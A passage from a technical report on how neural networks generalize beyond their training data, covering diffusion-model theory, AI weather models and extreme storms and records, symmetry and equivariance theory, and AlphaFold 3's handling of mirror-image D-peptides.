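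The equation implies that correlations spread as in Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a liquid. Early in the process, *a* must increase fourfold for correlations to extend twice as far. Neogi and Iqbal report that the mutual information between two points, a measure of how much one pixel's value helps predict another's, grew as predicted on a toy grid of +1s and −1s and on MNIST. Both datasets are very simple, and the theory describes how structure begins to form but not which picture results.

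Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, extend the approach from image generation to networks that reconstruct a picture from blurred or incomplete measurements, as in tomography and magnetic resonance imaging. They derive the best estimator with and without constraints. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, study why diffusion models trained on independent data produce consistent pictures. They develop the theory for linear denoisers and then check its predictions on deep networks.

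This is not yet a theory of large text-to-image systems. Kamb and Ganguli tested models that took, at most, a class label, such as the type of clothing, rather than a text prompt. Larger generators rely on attention, which Kamb and Ganguli's formulas don't include, and usually work on a compressed code of the image, so a patch of the code is not a patch of pixels. The exact formula would also take far too much computation at that scale. A billion training images of 512 by 512 pixels contain about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> patches, and each would have to be compared with the patch around every pixel of the new image at every step.

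For large systems, the theory offers a qualitative forecast. Textures and small parts should be right even in pictures unlike any in the training set, and errors should concentrate where distant parts have to agree, as with the number of legs. How strongly this holds depends on how well a system's attention layers connect those distant parts, and the only relevant measurement here is the CIFAR10 result of 0.77. The theory does not predict whether a generator can combine whole properties, such as the color of one object with the shape of another. Researchers have studied that question with video models.

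## Weather models: storms in a new place and storms of a new strength

A tropical cyclone can differ from a forecasting model's training data in location or in strength. A strong storm in an ocean where the training data had only weak ones is a shift along a symmetry, so the explanation predicts success. A storm stronger than any in the training data is an extrapolation in strength, so the explanation gives no reason to expect success. Researchers have tested both cases on the same network with the same kind of storm.

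AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network trains on about 40 years of such data to predict the state of the global atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. For longer forecasts, each prediction becomes the next input. FourCastNet, one of the first such models, uses 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, at about a million grid points. It forecasts in six-hour steps and has no built-in equations of motion.

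A tropical cyclone draws its energy from water vapor that condenses in rising air and releases heat, whichever ocean it is in. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around its center approximately obey

*g* · ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*<sup>2</sup>/*r* + *f V*

- *g* · ∂*Z*/∂*r* is the inward push from the low pressure at the center. *g* is gravity, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and *r* is the distance from the center.
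- *V* is the speed of the wind around the center.
- *f* is the Coriolis parameter, which accounts for the Earth's rotation and depends only on latitude.

With a wind of 50 meters per second, 50 km from the center and at 20 degrees north, the first term on the right is 0.05 m/s² and the second is 0.0025 m/s². The second term, which depends on location, is about 5% of the total, and it doesn't change if the storm moves from the Atlantic to the Pacific at the same latitude. The symmetry is only approximate for the storm as a whole, because the large-scale winds around it differ between oceans.

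### Training without the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on edited versions of the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger. Their main edit removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which is roughly equivalent to removing all storms of Category 3 or higher on the five-step hurricane scale.

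| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter, but none with a strong cyclone | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | A quarter, including all with a strong cyclone | Pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | About half as many | Pressure well below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms |
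| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | About a tenth as many | Pressure well below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all, and each took about a week on four processors. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5, but the label is loose, because more than 20 real storms reached that category in those years and many appear weaker in ERA5 than they were. Each forecast started either one day before the storm reached 988 hPa or one day after. Each network used 51 slightly different starting states per storm, so the five networks from a training set tested on all 20 storms produced 5,100 forecasts for each starting time.

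Networks trained without strong cyclones followed a growing storm for about a day. As it neared 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Sun and colleagues give pressure curves over time rather than an average error, but the real storms went below 970 hPa, so the predicted pressure at peak strength was typically too high by about 10 hPa or more. No forecast realistically reached the lowest observed pressure, though a few got down to 970 hPa because the simulation became unstable and broke down.

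In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. To a forecaster, these would have looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate Category 3 storm.

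When forecasts began with a storm already deeper than 988 hPa, these networks weakened it, back toward the range of strengths in their training data. The simple ReLU networks described earlier instead continue in a straight line outside their training range. Sun and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs because forecasts became unstable without it, and this may have contributed to the weakening, though the study did not test this. A network that learns to predict a normal next state from a noisy one might treat a very deep storm as noise, much as a diffusion model moves a noisy picture toward its training images.

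The controls rule out several other explanations. Removing a quarter of the data at random did no harm as long as the strong storms stayed in. The networks trained without strong cyclones also did as well as the networks trained on all the data at forecasting global weather, tropical weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. The usual scores did not reveal the problem, as with the speech recognizers that differed only on unfamiliar recordings.

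Low pressure was not new to these networks either, because the reduced training set still contained plenty of storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds depend much less closely on central pressure than a tropical cyclone's do. A tropical cyclone of 960 hPa therefore combines a familiar pressure with a pattern of winds, heat and moisture that was absent from the training data at that strength. A check of each variable's range separately would have classified the storm as familiar.

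### Strong storms from another ocean

The networks trained on strong cyclones in other oceans did much better. They predicted strengthening from both starting points for every storm tested in the ocean whose strong cyclones were left out of training. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones performed about as well as those trained on all the data.

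Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly encode latitude, longitude and topography. A network could have learned that pressure in the tropical Atlantic never drops below 988 hPa, which was true of every training example. The face generator in the previous section learned a similar rule about where eyes go. FourCastNet instead applied much of what it had learned in one ocean to another.

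The transfer was incomplete, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks saw too few strong storms in training. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the snapshots in the main cut. It is less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounts for only about 9%. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms kept roughly nine tenths of the strong-storm examples and still did worse on Atlantic storms than the full version. Some of what FourCastNet learned about strong storms is probably specific to the region where they occurred. Removing the same number of strong storms at random across all oceans would help separate the two explanations, but the random removal in this study kept every strong storm.

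Good forecasts of strong storms also don't mean that the network learned the wind equation above. Within about 200 km of the center, the winds and pressures in FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it. The networks trained on all the data forecast the storms' strength far more accurately than those trained without strong cyclones, but they did no better at satisfying the equation.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

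The cyclone experiment grew out of an April 2024 storm that dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, forecast the storm. The highest value for that area in their training data was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

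They distinguish two ways a model could get such an event right. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same region. Translocation means learning from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. In this report's terms, translocation relies on a symmetry.

Translocation is plausible because the Dubai storm was a cyclone of a kind common outside the tropics, and the training data held many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more. The storm's northward flow of moisture had no precedent near Dubai but was within the range for that band. In tests that altered the input at different places, GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai depended mostly on local conditions, with some influence from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

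The similar storms are good evidence of translocation, but the measurement of distant influence is weaker evidence. It shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai uses today's weather in distant places, whereas translocation requires the model to apply to Dubai what it learned from other storms in other years. The network in the pixel world does this while seeing only 3 by 3 pixels at a time, because it uses the same filter everywhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that proof would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which they considered too expensive.

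Their evidence against extrapolation is also indirect. They took the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, which reached about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. They argue that if the model underestimates storms within the range of its training data, it is unlikely to extrapolate beyond that range.

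But the shortfall could have a different cause. Many AI weather models are trained to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will drop 60 mm on one of two neighboring towns, with equal chances. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 30 mm for both. This blurring grows with lead time, which probably explains why FuXi exceeded the local record one day ahead but not five days ahead. Sun and colleagues accept that the blurring could have hidden some real ability to extrapolate.

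### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied large numbers of events rather than single storms. They defined a record as the highest or lowest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid point and calendar month. In 2020, land areas broke 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

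The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

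A local record doesn't necessarily require a global model to extrapolate, though. A 35 °C day may break the record in a Siberian town, but the training data contain many such days in Spain. If models transfer what they learn between places, they should have been able to predict many of these records, so the result looks like evidence against translocation as well.

Much of the pattern can arise without any failure to extrapolate. Suppose the best possible forecast for a set of days is 38 °C, the actual temperatures scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The days that break the record average about 41 °C, so this forecast is about 3 °C too low on those days. On days that break it by at least 2 °C, the forecast is about 4.7 °C too low on average. The error grows with the margin because we picked the days by how far their temperatures exceeded the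 record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

To address the problem with picking days by their outcome, Zhang and colleagues also compared forecasts on occasions when both models predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But the choice of reference data matters too. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's own starting analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the observed records with either reference.

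A later paper co-authored by Zhang, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), narrows the disagreement. It compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, on records set in 2022. HRES tended to do better when only the records that occurred were scored, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. The AI models missed more records, and HRES predicted more records that never occurred. Most of the difference came from forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, and little from how well the forecasts distinguished record days from other days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts, after which GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in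 most settings, including at record thresholds. So the earlier AI models' forecasts contained useful information about records, but their predicted values were too moderate.

### The newer models

Newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of one average. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on records set over land in 2022. They scored the part of each forecast beyond the old record and counted both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind at the old record, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, also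 find that AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS on record heat in all regions, and weather-station data support their result.

A model can score better on records without better forecasting the records that happened. About 99% of the improvement on heat for WeatherNext 2, one of the four AI models, came from occasions when no record was broken. On the heat records that did occur, its full forecasts were 3% worse than those of IFS-ENS. The AI models' lead grew for heat far beyond the old record, but partly because IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times too often, and only 28 cases of it occurred in the sample. The evidence for their lead is stronger for extreme cold. All four AI models did better than IFS-ENS on the 203 cases that occurred of cold at least two standard deviations beyond the record.

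In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 tropical cyclones of Category 1 or higher, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They compared tracks only for storms with enough usable forecasts. GenCast gave the observed positions a higher probability than IFS-ENS did for 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, and FourCastNet 3 did so for 58%. FGN did so for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025.

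GenCast and FGN still predicted peak storm winds that were too weak in 2025, while IFS-ENS stayed closer to the reference. In the GenCast and FGN forecasts, storms with lower pressure did tend to have stronger winds, as they should. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. This correlation doesn't show that the wind was right for a given pressure, and it is a less strict test than the wind equation that FourCastNet's forecasts failed.

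These results are better than the earlier work might suggest, but they do not contradict the removed-cyclone experiment. Chalumeau and colleagues used models trained on decades of weather that included strong cyclones, so the fair comparison is with the FourCastNet networks trained on the full data, which also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Better tracks are weak evidence of extrapolation, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare, and even the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted paths about as well as the others.

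The best-supported finding is that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to Category 5, but could apply much of what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. The newer models' success on cyclones and local temperature records is compatible with both explanations. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that a new local record may resemble conditions from other places in a global model's training data. They don't measure how many of the 2022 records were unusual globally.

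Retraining GenCast or FGN without strong cyclones would test this directly. The 25 FourCastNet networks already took about 700 processor-days, and Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models need much more computation to train. In simulated motion, by contrast, researchers can set the range of speeds themselves with little computation. If a newer model trained without strong cyclones still predicted Category 5 storms, its design or training method would have to supply the missing rule, because it would have learned from the same weak cyclones that were not enough for FourCastNet.

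## Mirror-image proteins and rotated digits: when the data and the task disagree about a symmetry

A network's design can supply a rule that the training data lack, but this helps only if the rule holds for the task. Suppose a digit classifier is built to give an image the same label after a 180-degree rotation. This does no harm for 0 or 8, but a printed 6 rotated this way is a 9, so the classifier has to give both digits the same label. If 6s and 9s are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, and neither more data nor a larger network can change that.

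A task can also have a symmetry that the data lack. The forces that fold proteins work almost identically in mirror image, but living things make proteins in only one of the two mirror forms. A network trained on natural proteins gets almost no examples of the other form, although physics allows it.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a general account of the 6 and 9 problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the right answer for an input *x*, let *p*(*x*) be how probable that input is, and let *g* be a transformation that the network respects by design. For any input that occurs in the data, there are three possibilities:

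- The symmetry is correct at *x* if the transformed input *gx* also occurs and its right answer is the transformed answer, so *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*). When the answer is a label, this means that the label stays the same.
- The symmetry is incorrect at *x* if *gx* occurs but *f*(*gx*) ≠ *g f*(*x*).
- The symmetry is extrinsic at *x* if *gx* never occurs, so *p*(*gx*) = 0.

One dataset can contain correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry. Under a half-turn, the symmetry is correct for 0, which still looks like a 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

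The definitions imply a lower bound on an invariant network's error. The orbit of an input *x* is the set of all inputs that the transformations can turn it into. An invariant network gives the whole orbit one label, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most probable label there. The inputs with other labels, added up over all orbits, give the smallest possible error. In a dataset with 70% sixes and 30% nines, the minimum is 30%. With ten equally common digits, 6 and 9 make up a fifth of the data and the network gets half of them wrong, so the minimum is 10%. If the network predicts a number instead, its best answer for an orbit is the average of the right answers, and its smallest squared error is their variance within each orbit, averaged over the data. A flexible enough invariant network can reach these minimums.

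Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Digits | Network | All digits | 6 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | Ordinary | 96.6 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| Printed | Invariant | 92.5 | 63.1 | 76.2 | 96.9 |
| Handwritten | Ordinary | 98.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Handwritten | Invariant | 96.2 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 91.8 |

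The invariant network did somewhat better on printed digits than the 90% ceiling, probably because a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten sixes and nines differ more, so accuracy on handwriting falls by only a few points. It falls most on 2, because a flipped 2 looks like a 5. Anyone who knew the shapes of the digits could have predicted most of these losses before training. This is harder for other kinds of data because the bound requires knowing how probable each input is, which Wang and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

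An extrinsic symmetry is harder to judge, because the data neither confirm nor contradict it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three terms, argues that it may still help a network learn. Wang and colleagues showed that it can also hurt. Their simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a network that reflected its action whenever the scene was reflected, a symmetry that is incorrect for this task. When they mixed the task with one in which left and right didn't matter, the robot's success rate closely followed the theoretical maximum.

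They then gave the two sides of the workspace different shades of gray, so that a reflected scene never occurred in the data. The symmetry was now extrinsic, and the symmetric network could in principle tell left from right by the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network. The ordinary network could use position directly, but the symmetric one had to learn which shades belonged to which side.

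These results all concern test inputs from the training distribution. Outside it, an extrinsic symmetry matters more, because it determines the network's answer on inputs the training data don't cover. A network that is invariant to half-turns labels an upside-down 4 as a 4 even if it was trained only on upright digits. Convolutional image generators benefit from symmetry in the same way when they place a familiar patch somewhere it never appeared in the training images.

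### Proteins come in one of two mirror forms

Your left and right hands have the same parts at the same distances from each other, but no rotation turns one into the other. A molecule is chiral if it differs from its mirror image in the same way. Of the 20 standard amino acids in proteins, 19 are chiral, with an L form and a D form that are mirror images. Cells build proteins almost entirely from the L forms.

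A chain of D amino acids should fold into the exact mirror image of the L chain with the same sequence, because the electromagnetic forces between atoms work the same way in a mirror image. (The weak nuclear force doesn't, but its effect on molecules is tiny.) Some descriptions of a protein leave out its handedness. *Automated method to differentiate between native and mirror protein models* notes that mirror-image backbones have identical contact maps, which record the amino acids that lie close together.

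Drug designers are interested in D-peptides, which are short chains of D amino acids. The enzymes that break down ordinary proteins don't recognize them, so they last longer in the body. Such a drug has to bind to L-proteins, so the drug and its target have opposite handedness.

Pairing a D-peptide with an L-protein is not a shift along a symmetry. Reflecting a known complex of an L-protein and an L-peptide gives a D-protein with a D-peptide. Reflecting a D-peptide bound to an L-protein gives an L-peptide bound to a D-protein, which is just as rare in the data. In nearly all known complexes the partners have the same handedness, and this pair breaks that pattern. But the atoms where the partners touch still attract and repel each other by the usual rules. A network that learned those local rules might get the pair right, while one that relies on shared handedness should fail.

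### AlphaFold 3 and D-peptides

AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the joint three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?*, Childs, Zhou and Donald (2025) ran 3,255 experiments with the model on D-peptides bound to L-proteins, explicitly specifying the D form in the inputs. Across the evaluated predictions, AlphaFold 3 gave the peptide's amino acids the wrong handedness 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

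AlphaFold 3's developers had reported a chirality error rate of 4.4% on PoseBusters, a benchmark with many kinds of chiral molecules. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* points out that they did not break this figure down by type of molecule, so some types could have a much higher rate. The errors also occur in small molecules. When Goddard and Croll (2026) asked AlphaFold 3 for the biologically relevant form of lactic acid, three of the five predictions had the wrong handedness.

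Running AlphaFold 3 with more random seeds did not lower its error rate on D-peptides. The model also often folded them incorrectly or put them in the binding pocket the wrong way round. Its confidence scores did not distinguish good predictions from bad ones, so a user without the true structure would have had no warning.

If AlphaFold 3 had treated every D amino acid as its L form, the error rate would have been close to 100%. *HighRes_Builder*, which describes a tool for modeling proteins with unusual amino acids, reports behavior closer to this. In its test, AlphaFold 3 consistently turned D amino acids into L ones and got about 64% of handedness right overall, whichever program had produced the input shapes. It is not clear why the two tests gave different results, but in both, the handedness in the input influenced the output much less than it should have.

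AlphaFold 2, the previous version, cannot represent the D form. It attaches a small set of coordinate axes to each amino acid, and the right-handed definition of these axes fixes the chirality in advance (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design*). AlphaFold 3 places individual atoms, so it can produce both forms, but it has to learn when to produce each one.

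### A mirrored target gets a mirrored peptide

To avoid generating D-peptides directly, designers can reflect the L-protein on a computer, design an L-peptide that binds to the reflected protein, and reflect the whole complex back. Reflection doesn't change how strongly the two bind, so the result is a D-peptide that binds to the real protein. But the pairing is still unfamiliar, because the model has to design an L-peptide for a D-protein.

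Yang and colleagues tested how often design models produce peptides with the intended handedness for natural targets that need L-peptides and for reflected targets that lead to D-peptides. Some of the models are equivariant to reflections as well as to rotations and shifts. Others have L handedness built in.

| Model | Treatment of handedness | L-peptide task | D-peptide task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketXMol | Equivariant to reflections | 57.8% | 43.1% |
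| UniMoMo, trained on peptides | Equivariant to reflections | 77.0% | 23.9% |
| UniMoMo, also trained on antibodies and small molecules | Equivariant to reflections | 84.8% | 15.7% |
| RFDiffusion | L form built in | 100% | 100% |
| PepMirror (cross-product version) | Learned | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the models that are equivariant to reflections, the two percentages add up to about 100. When the target is reflected, the whole design is reflected with it, so every L amino acid becomes a D one. The theory predicts these errors, which would be correct answers if the task shared the models' symmetry. The designs are physically plausible, since a D-peptide can bind a D-protein as well as an L-peptide binds the natural one, but they are useless here because the designer needs partners of opposite handedness. Better training on natural complexes therefore makes these models worse at the D-peptide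 task, as the two versions of UniMoMo show.

Yang and colleagues made PepMirror by removing the reflection symmetry from UniMoMo and keeping its other symmetries. UniMoMo's network keeps a set of arrows for each atom and uses their lengths to compute a code for each amino acid. Reversing the sign of every coordinate changes handedness just as a mirror does. It turns an arrow *u* into −*u*, which has the same length, so the network gives an amino acid and its mirror image the same code. The cross product *u* × *v* doesn't change, because both of its arrows change sign. Adding cross products to the ordinary arrows therefore lets the network tell the two forms apart. If an ordinary arrow of length 1 and a cross product of length 0.5 point the same way, their sum has length 1.5 for one form and 0.5 for its mirror image. The two sums have equal lengths only if the arrow and the cross product are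 perpendicular.

After training, the codes for the L and D forms of the same amino acid differed by about 0.01, while the codes for different amino acids differed by about 1. So PepMirror could tell a D-protein from an L-protein but treated them nearly the same way, and it designed L-peptides for both. In every complex it was trained on, the partners had the same handedness as each other.

RFDiffusion always gets the handedness right because it can produce only one, but its designs score worse on the unfamiliar pairing. Its average binding score in a docking program, where lower means stronger predicted binding, went from −3.30 on the L task to −1.77 on the D task. PepMirror's went from −4.27 to −4.15.

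Laboratory results are more mixed. Yang and colleagues generated 5,000 D-peptides for CD38, a drug target in a blood cancer, and had 12 synthesized. One bound with a dissociation constant of about 10 micromolar, which is fairly weak (a lower constant means stronger binding). Its mirror image, an L-peptide, bound about as strongly, so the results confirm that the peptide binds, but not that the model got the handedness-dependent contacts right.

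In *Mirror-Peptidizer*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used the reflection method and got stronger binders. They made nine D-peptides for MDM2, a cancer-related protein. Four bound, and the best had a dissociation constant of 11.9 nanomolar, more than 800 times lower than the CD38 peptide's. The targets differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. Ma and colleagues also have better evidence that their best peptide binds where they intended, because replacing one amino acid in MDM2's pocket weakened the binding 53-fold. Networks can apparently learn enough from natural proteins to model these pairs, so AlphaFold 3's failure on them seems to come from how it handles chirality.

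### Can a network learn a symmetry from examples?

The designers of these models knew about reflection in advance. If a symmetry isn't built into a network, the network has to learn it from data, which may show the symmetry for only some objects. A child turns toys around in every direction but mostly sees heavy furniture upright. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network with this kind of experience would recognize an upside-down chair.

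In one experiment, networks trained on handwritten MNIST digits rotated to eight angles, with the upright copies of one digit left out. The other nine digits appeared at every angle, and the networks had to recognize the tenth in its missing pose. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. A rotated 6 can look like a 9, which affects this test, but the results are averages over all ten choices of the missing digit. With more angles, accuracy improved gradually, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned the rule that rotating a digit does not change its label.

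Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. Under certain conditions, training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the training labels and a measure of similarity between inputs. This measure is the kernel, and the network's architecture fixes it before training. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the error on a missing pose is approximately

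*ε* = (1/λ<sub>*N*</sub>) / ⟨1/λ⟩

- The λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all pictures. Each measures how well the similarities support one pattern of labels.
- λ<sub>*N*</sub> belongs to the correct pattern, which is +1 for all pictures of one digit and −1 for all pictures of the other.
- ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all eigenvalues.

Suppose we have pictures of two digits, A (labeled +1) and B (labeled −1), each shown upright and upside down. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, *b* to the other picture of the same digit, and *a* to both pictures of the other digit. The four eigenvalues are 1 + 2*a* + *b*, 1 − *b* (twice) and 1 − 2*a* + *b*, and the last is λ<sub>*N*</sub>. Suppose we then remove the upright A and predict its label from the other three pictures.

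If *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, the error is 0.67 and the prediction is +0.33, which has the correct sign. If we swap the similarities, so that A's two poses look less like each other than like B, the error is 2.5 and the prediction is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. The calculation uses only the similarities, so although the network has examples of B in both poses with the same label, it does not infer from them that A also keeps its label when turned.

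In this theory, a symmetry carries over to a new class only when the classes are far apart or the known poses are close to the missing one. Rotated digits often fail this condition. An upside-down 4, for example, may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Adding angles helps because the nearest known pose is then more similar to the missing one. This is ordinary interpolation between neighbors, and the number of examples it needs multiplies when several symmetries combine. With 8 angles, 8 sizes and 8 positions, one object has 512 versions.

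The exception is a network that has the symmetry by design. Perin and Deny tested convolutional networks on digits shifted sideways, with one position missing for one digit. If the network averages over all positions at the end, every shifted copy of a digit has the same similarity to every other copy. Some eigenvalues are then zero, so the average of 1/λ is infinite and the predicted error is zero. The measured error was also zero, to numerical precision. A convolutional network that ended in a fully connected layer did not generalize well, even though it used the same filters at every position.

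The theory describes networks whose kernel stays fixed during training. Real networks can change their kernel as they learn features, and Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that such networks learn symmetries in some cases. Their experiments with ordinary trained networks agree with the theory, but only on small images of digits. When they compared the theory with a trained network on all ten digits, they used 13 original images per digit to keep the computation manageable. FourCastNet's partial transfer of strong storms between oceans suggests that larger networks can do better, although that experiment doesn't show how much of the transfer came from the network's design.

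### Training on transformed copies

Designers who know a symmetry but don't want to build it into the network can use data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples. For example, they can train on rotated copies of all ten digits, so the network doesn't have to transfer rotation from nine digits to the tenth.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves conditions under which data augmentation makes a Bayesian neural network equivariant. Such a network learns a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single setting. Augmentation makes the training objective symmetric, so under the theorem's conditions a network that is equivariant at the start of training remains so. If the objective has only one minimum, that minimum is equivariant. Ordinary networks start from random parameters and their objectives have many minimums,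 so the theorem helps explain why augmentation can make them equivariant but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, expect a single network trained with data augmentation to be only approximately equivariant, and only near the training data. Perin and Deny cite theoretical results, including Gerken and Kessel's, in which the average over an ensemble trained with full augmentation is equivariant even on inputs outside the training set. *SEIS* (2026), which measures how well a network's internal activity preserves geometric changes to its input, found that augmentation raised the equivariance score of image classifiers from about 0.45 to about 0.62, but the networks still lost much of the geometric information.

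Scale reduces the difference between the two approaches without clearly removing it. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers of different sizes to predict how rigid bodies interact. Equivariant models needed fewer examples, but the non-equivariant models caught up if they trained on augmented data for long enough. Given the same computing budget, the equivariant models did better at every budget tested. The evidence comes from a single benchmark with an exact symmetry, which is the best case for building the symmetry in.

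*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that strict equivariance can make predictions worse when measurements are noisy or biased, or when something breaks the symmetry, and that approximately equivariant networks can then work better. A built-in symmetry can also discard useful information. Lawrence and colleagues proved that an equivariant network trained by gradient descent learns the same solution from a dataset with uneven orientations as from a fully augmented one, so if almost all mugs in the data are upright, the network cannot use that fact.

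The part of AlphaFold 2 that produces the structure respects rotations and shifts by design. AlphaFold 3's developers judged this constraint unnecessary and dropped it, which made the network simpler. They used augmentation instead, training the network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure. AlphaFold 3's accuracy on ordinary proteins shows that a large model can be accurate without built-in rotation symmetry, but it doesn't show whether building it in would have saved computation.

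Adding reflected copies to the training set would not have solved the D-peptide problem in the same way. Reflecting every natural complex produces D-proteins bound to D-peptides, and by Lawrence and colleagues' argument, a network that is equivariant to reflections already behaves as if it had trained on both the originals and the copies. Neither set contains a D-peptide bound to an L-protein. PepMirror could design such pairs because Yang and colleagues removed the network's reflection symmetry but kept its codes for the two forms of an amino acid close together.

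## Video models trained on moving objects: new combinations and unseen speeds

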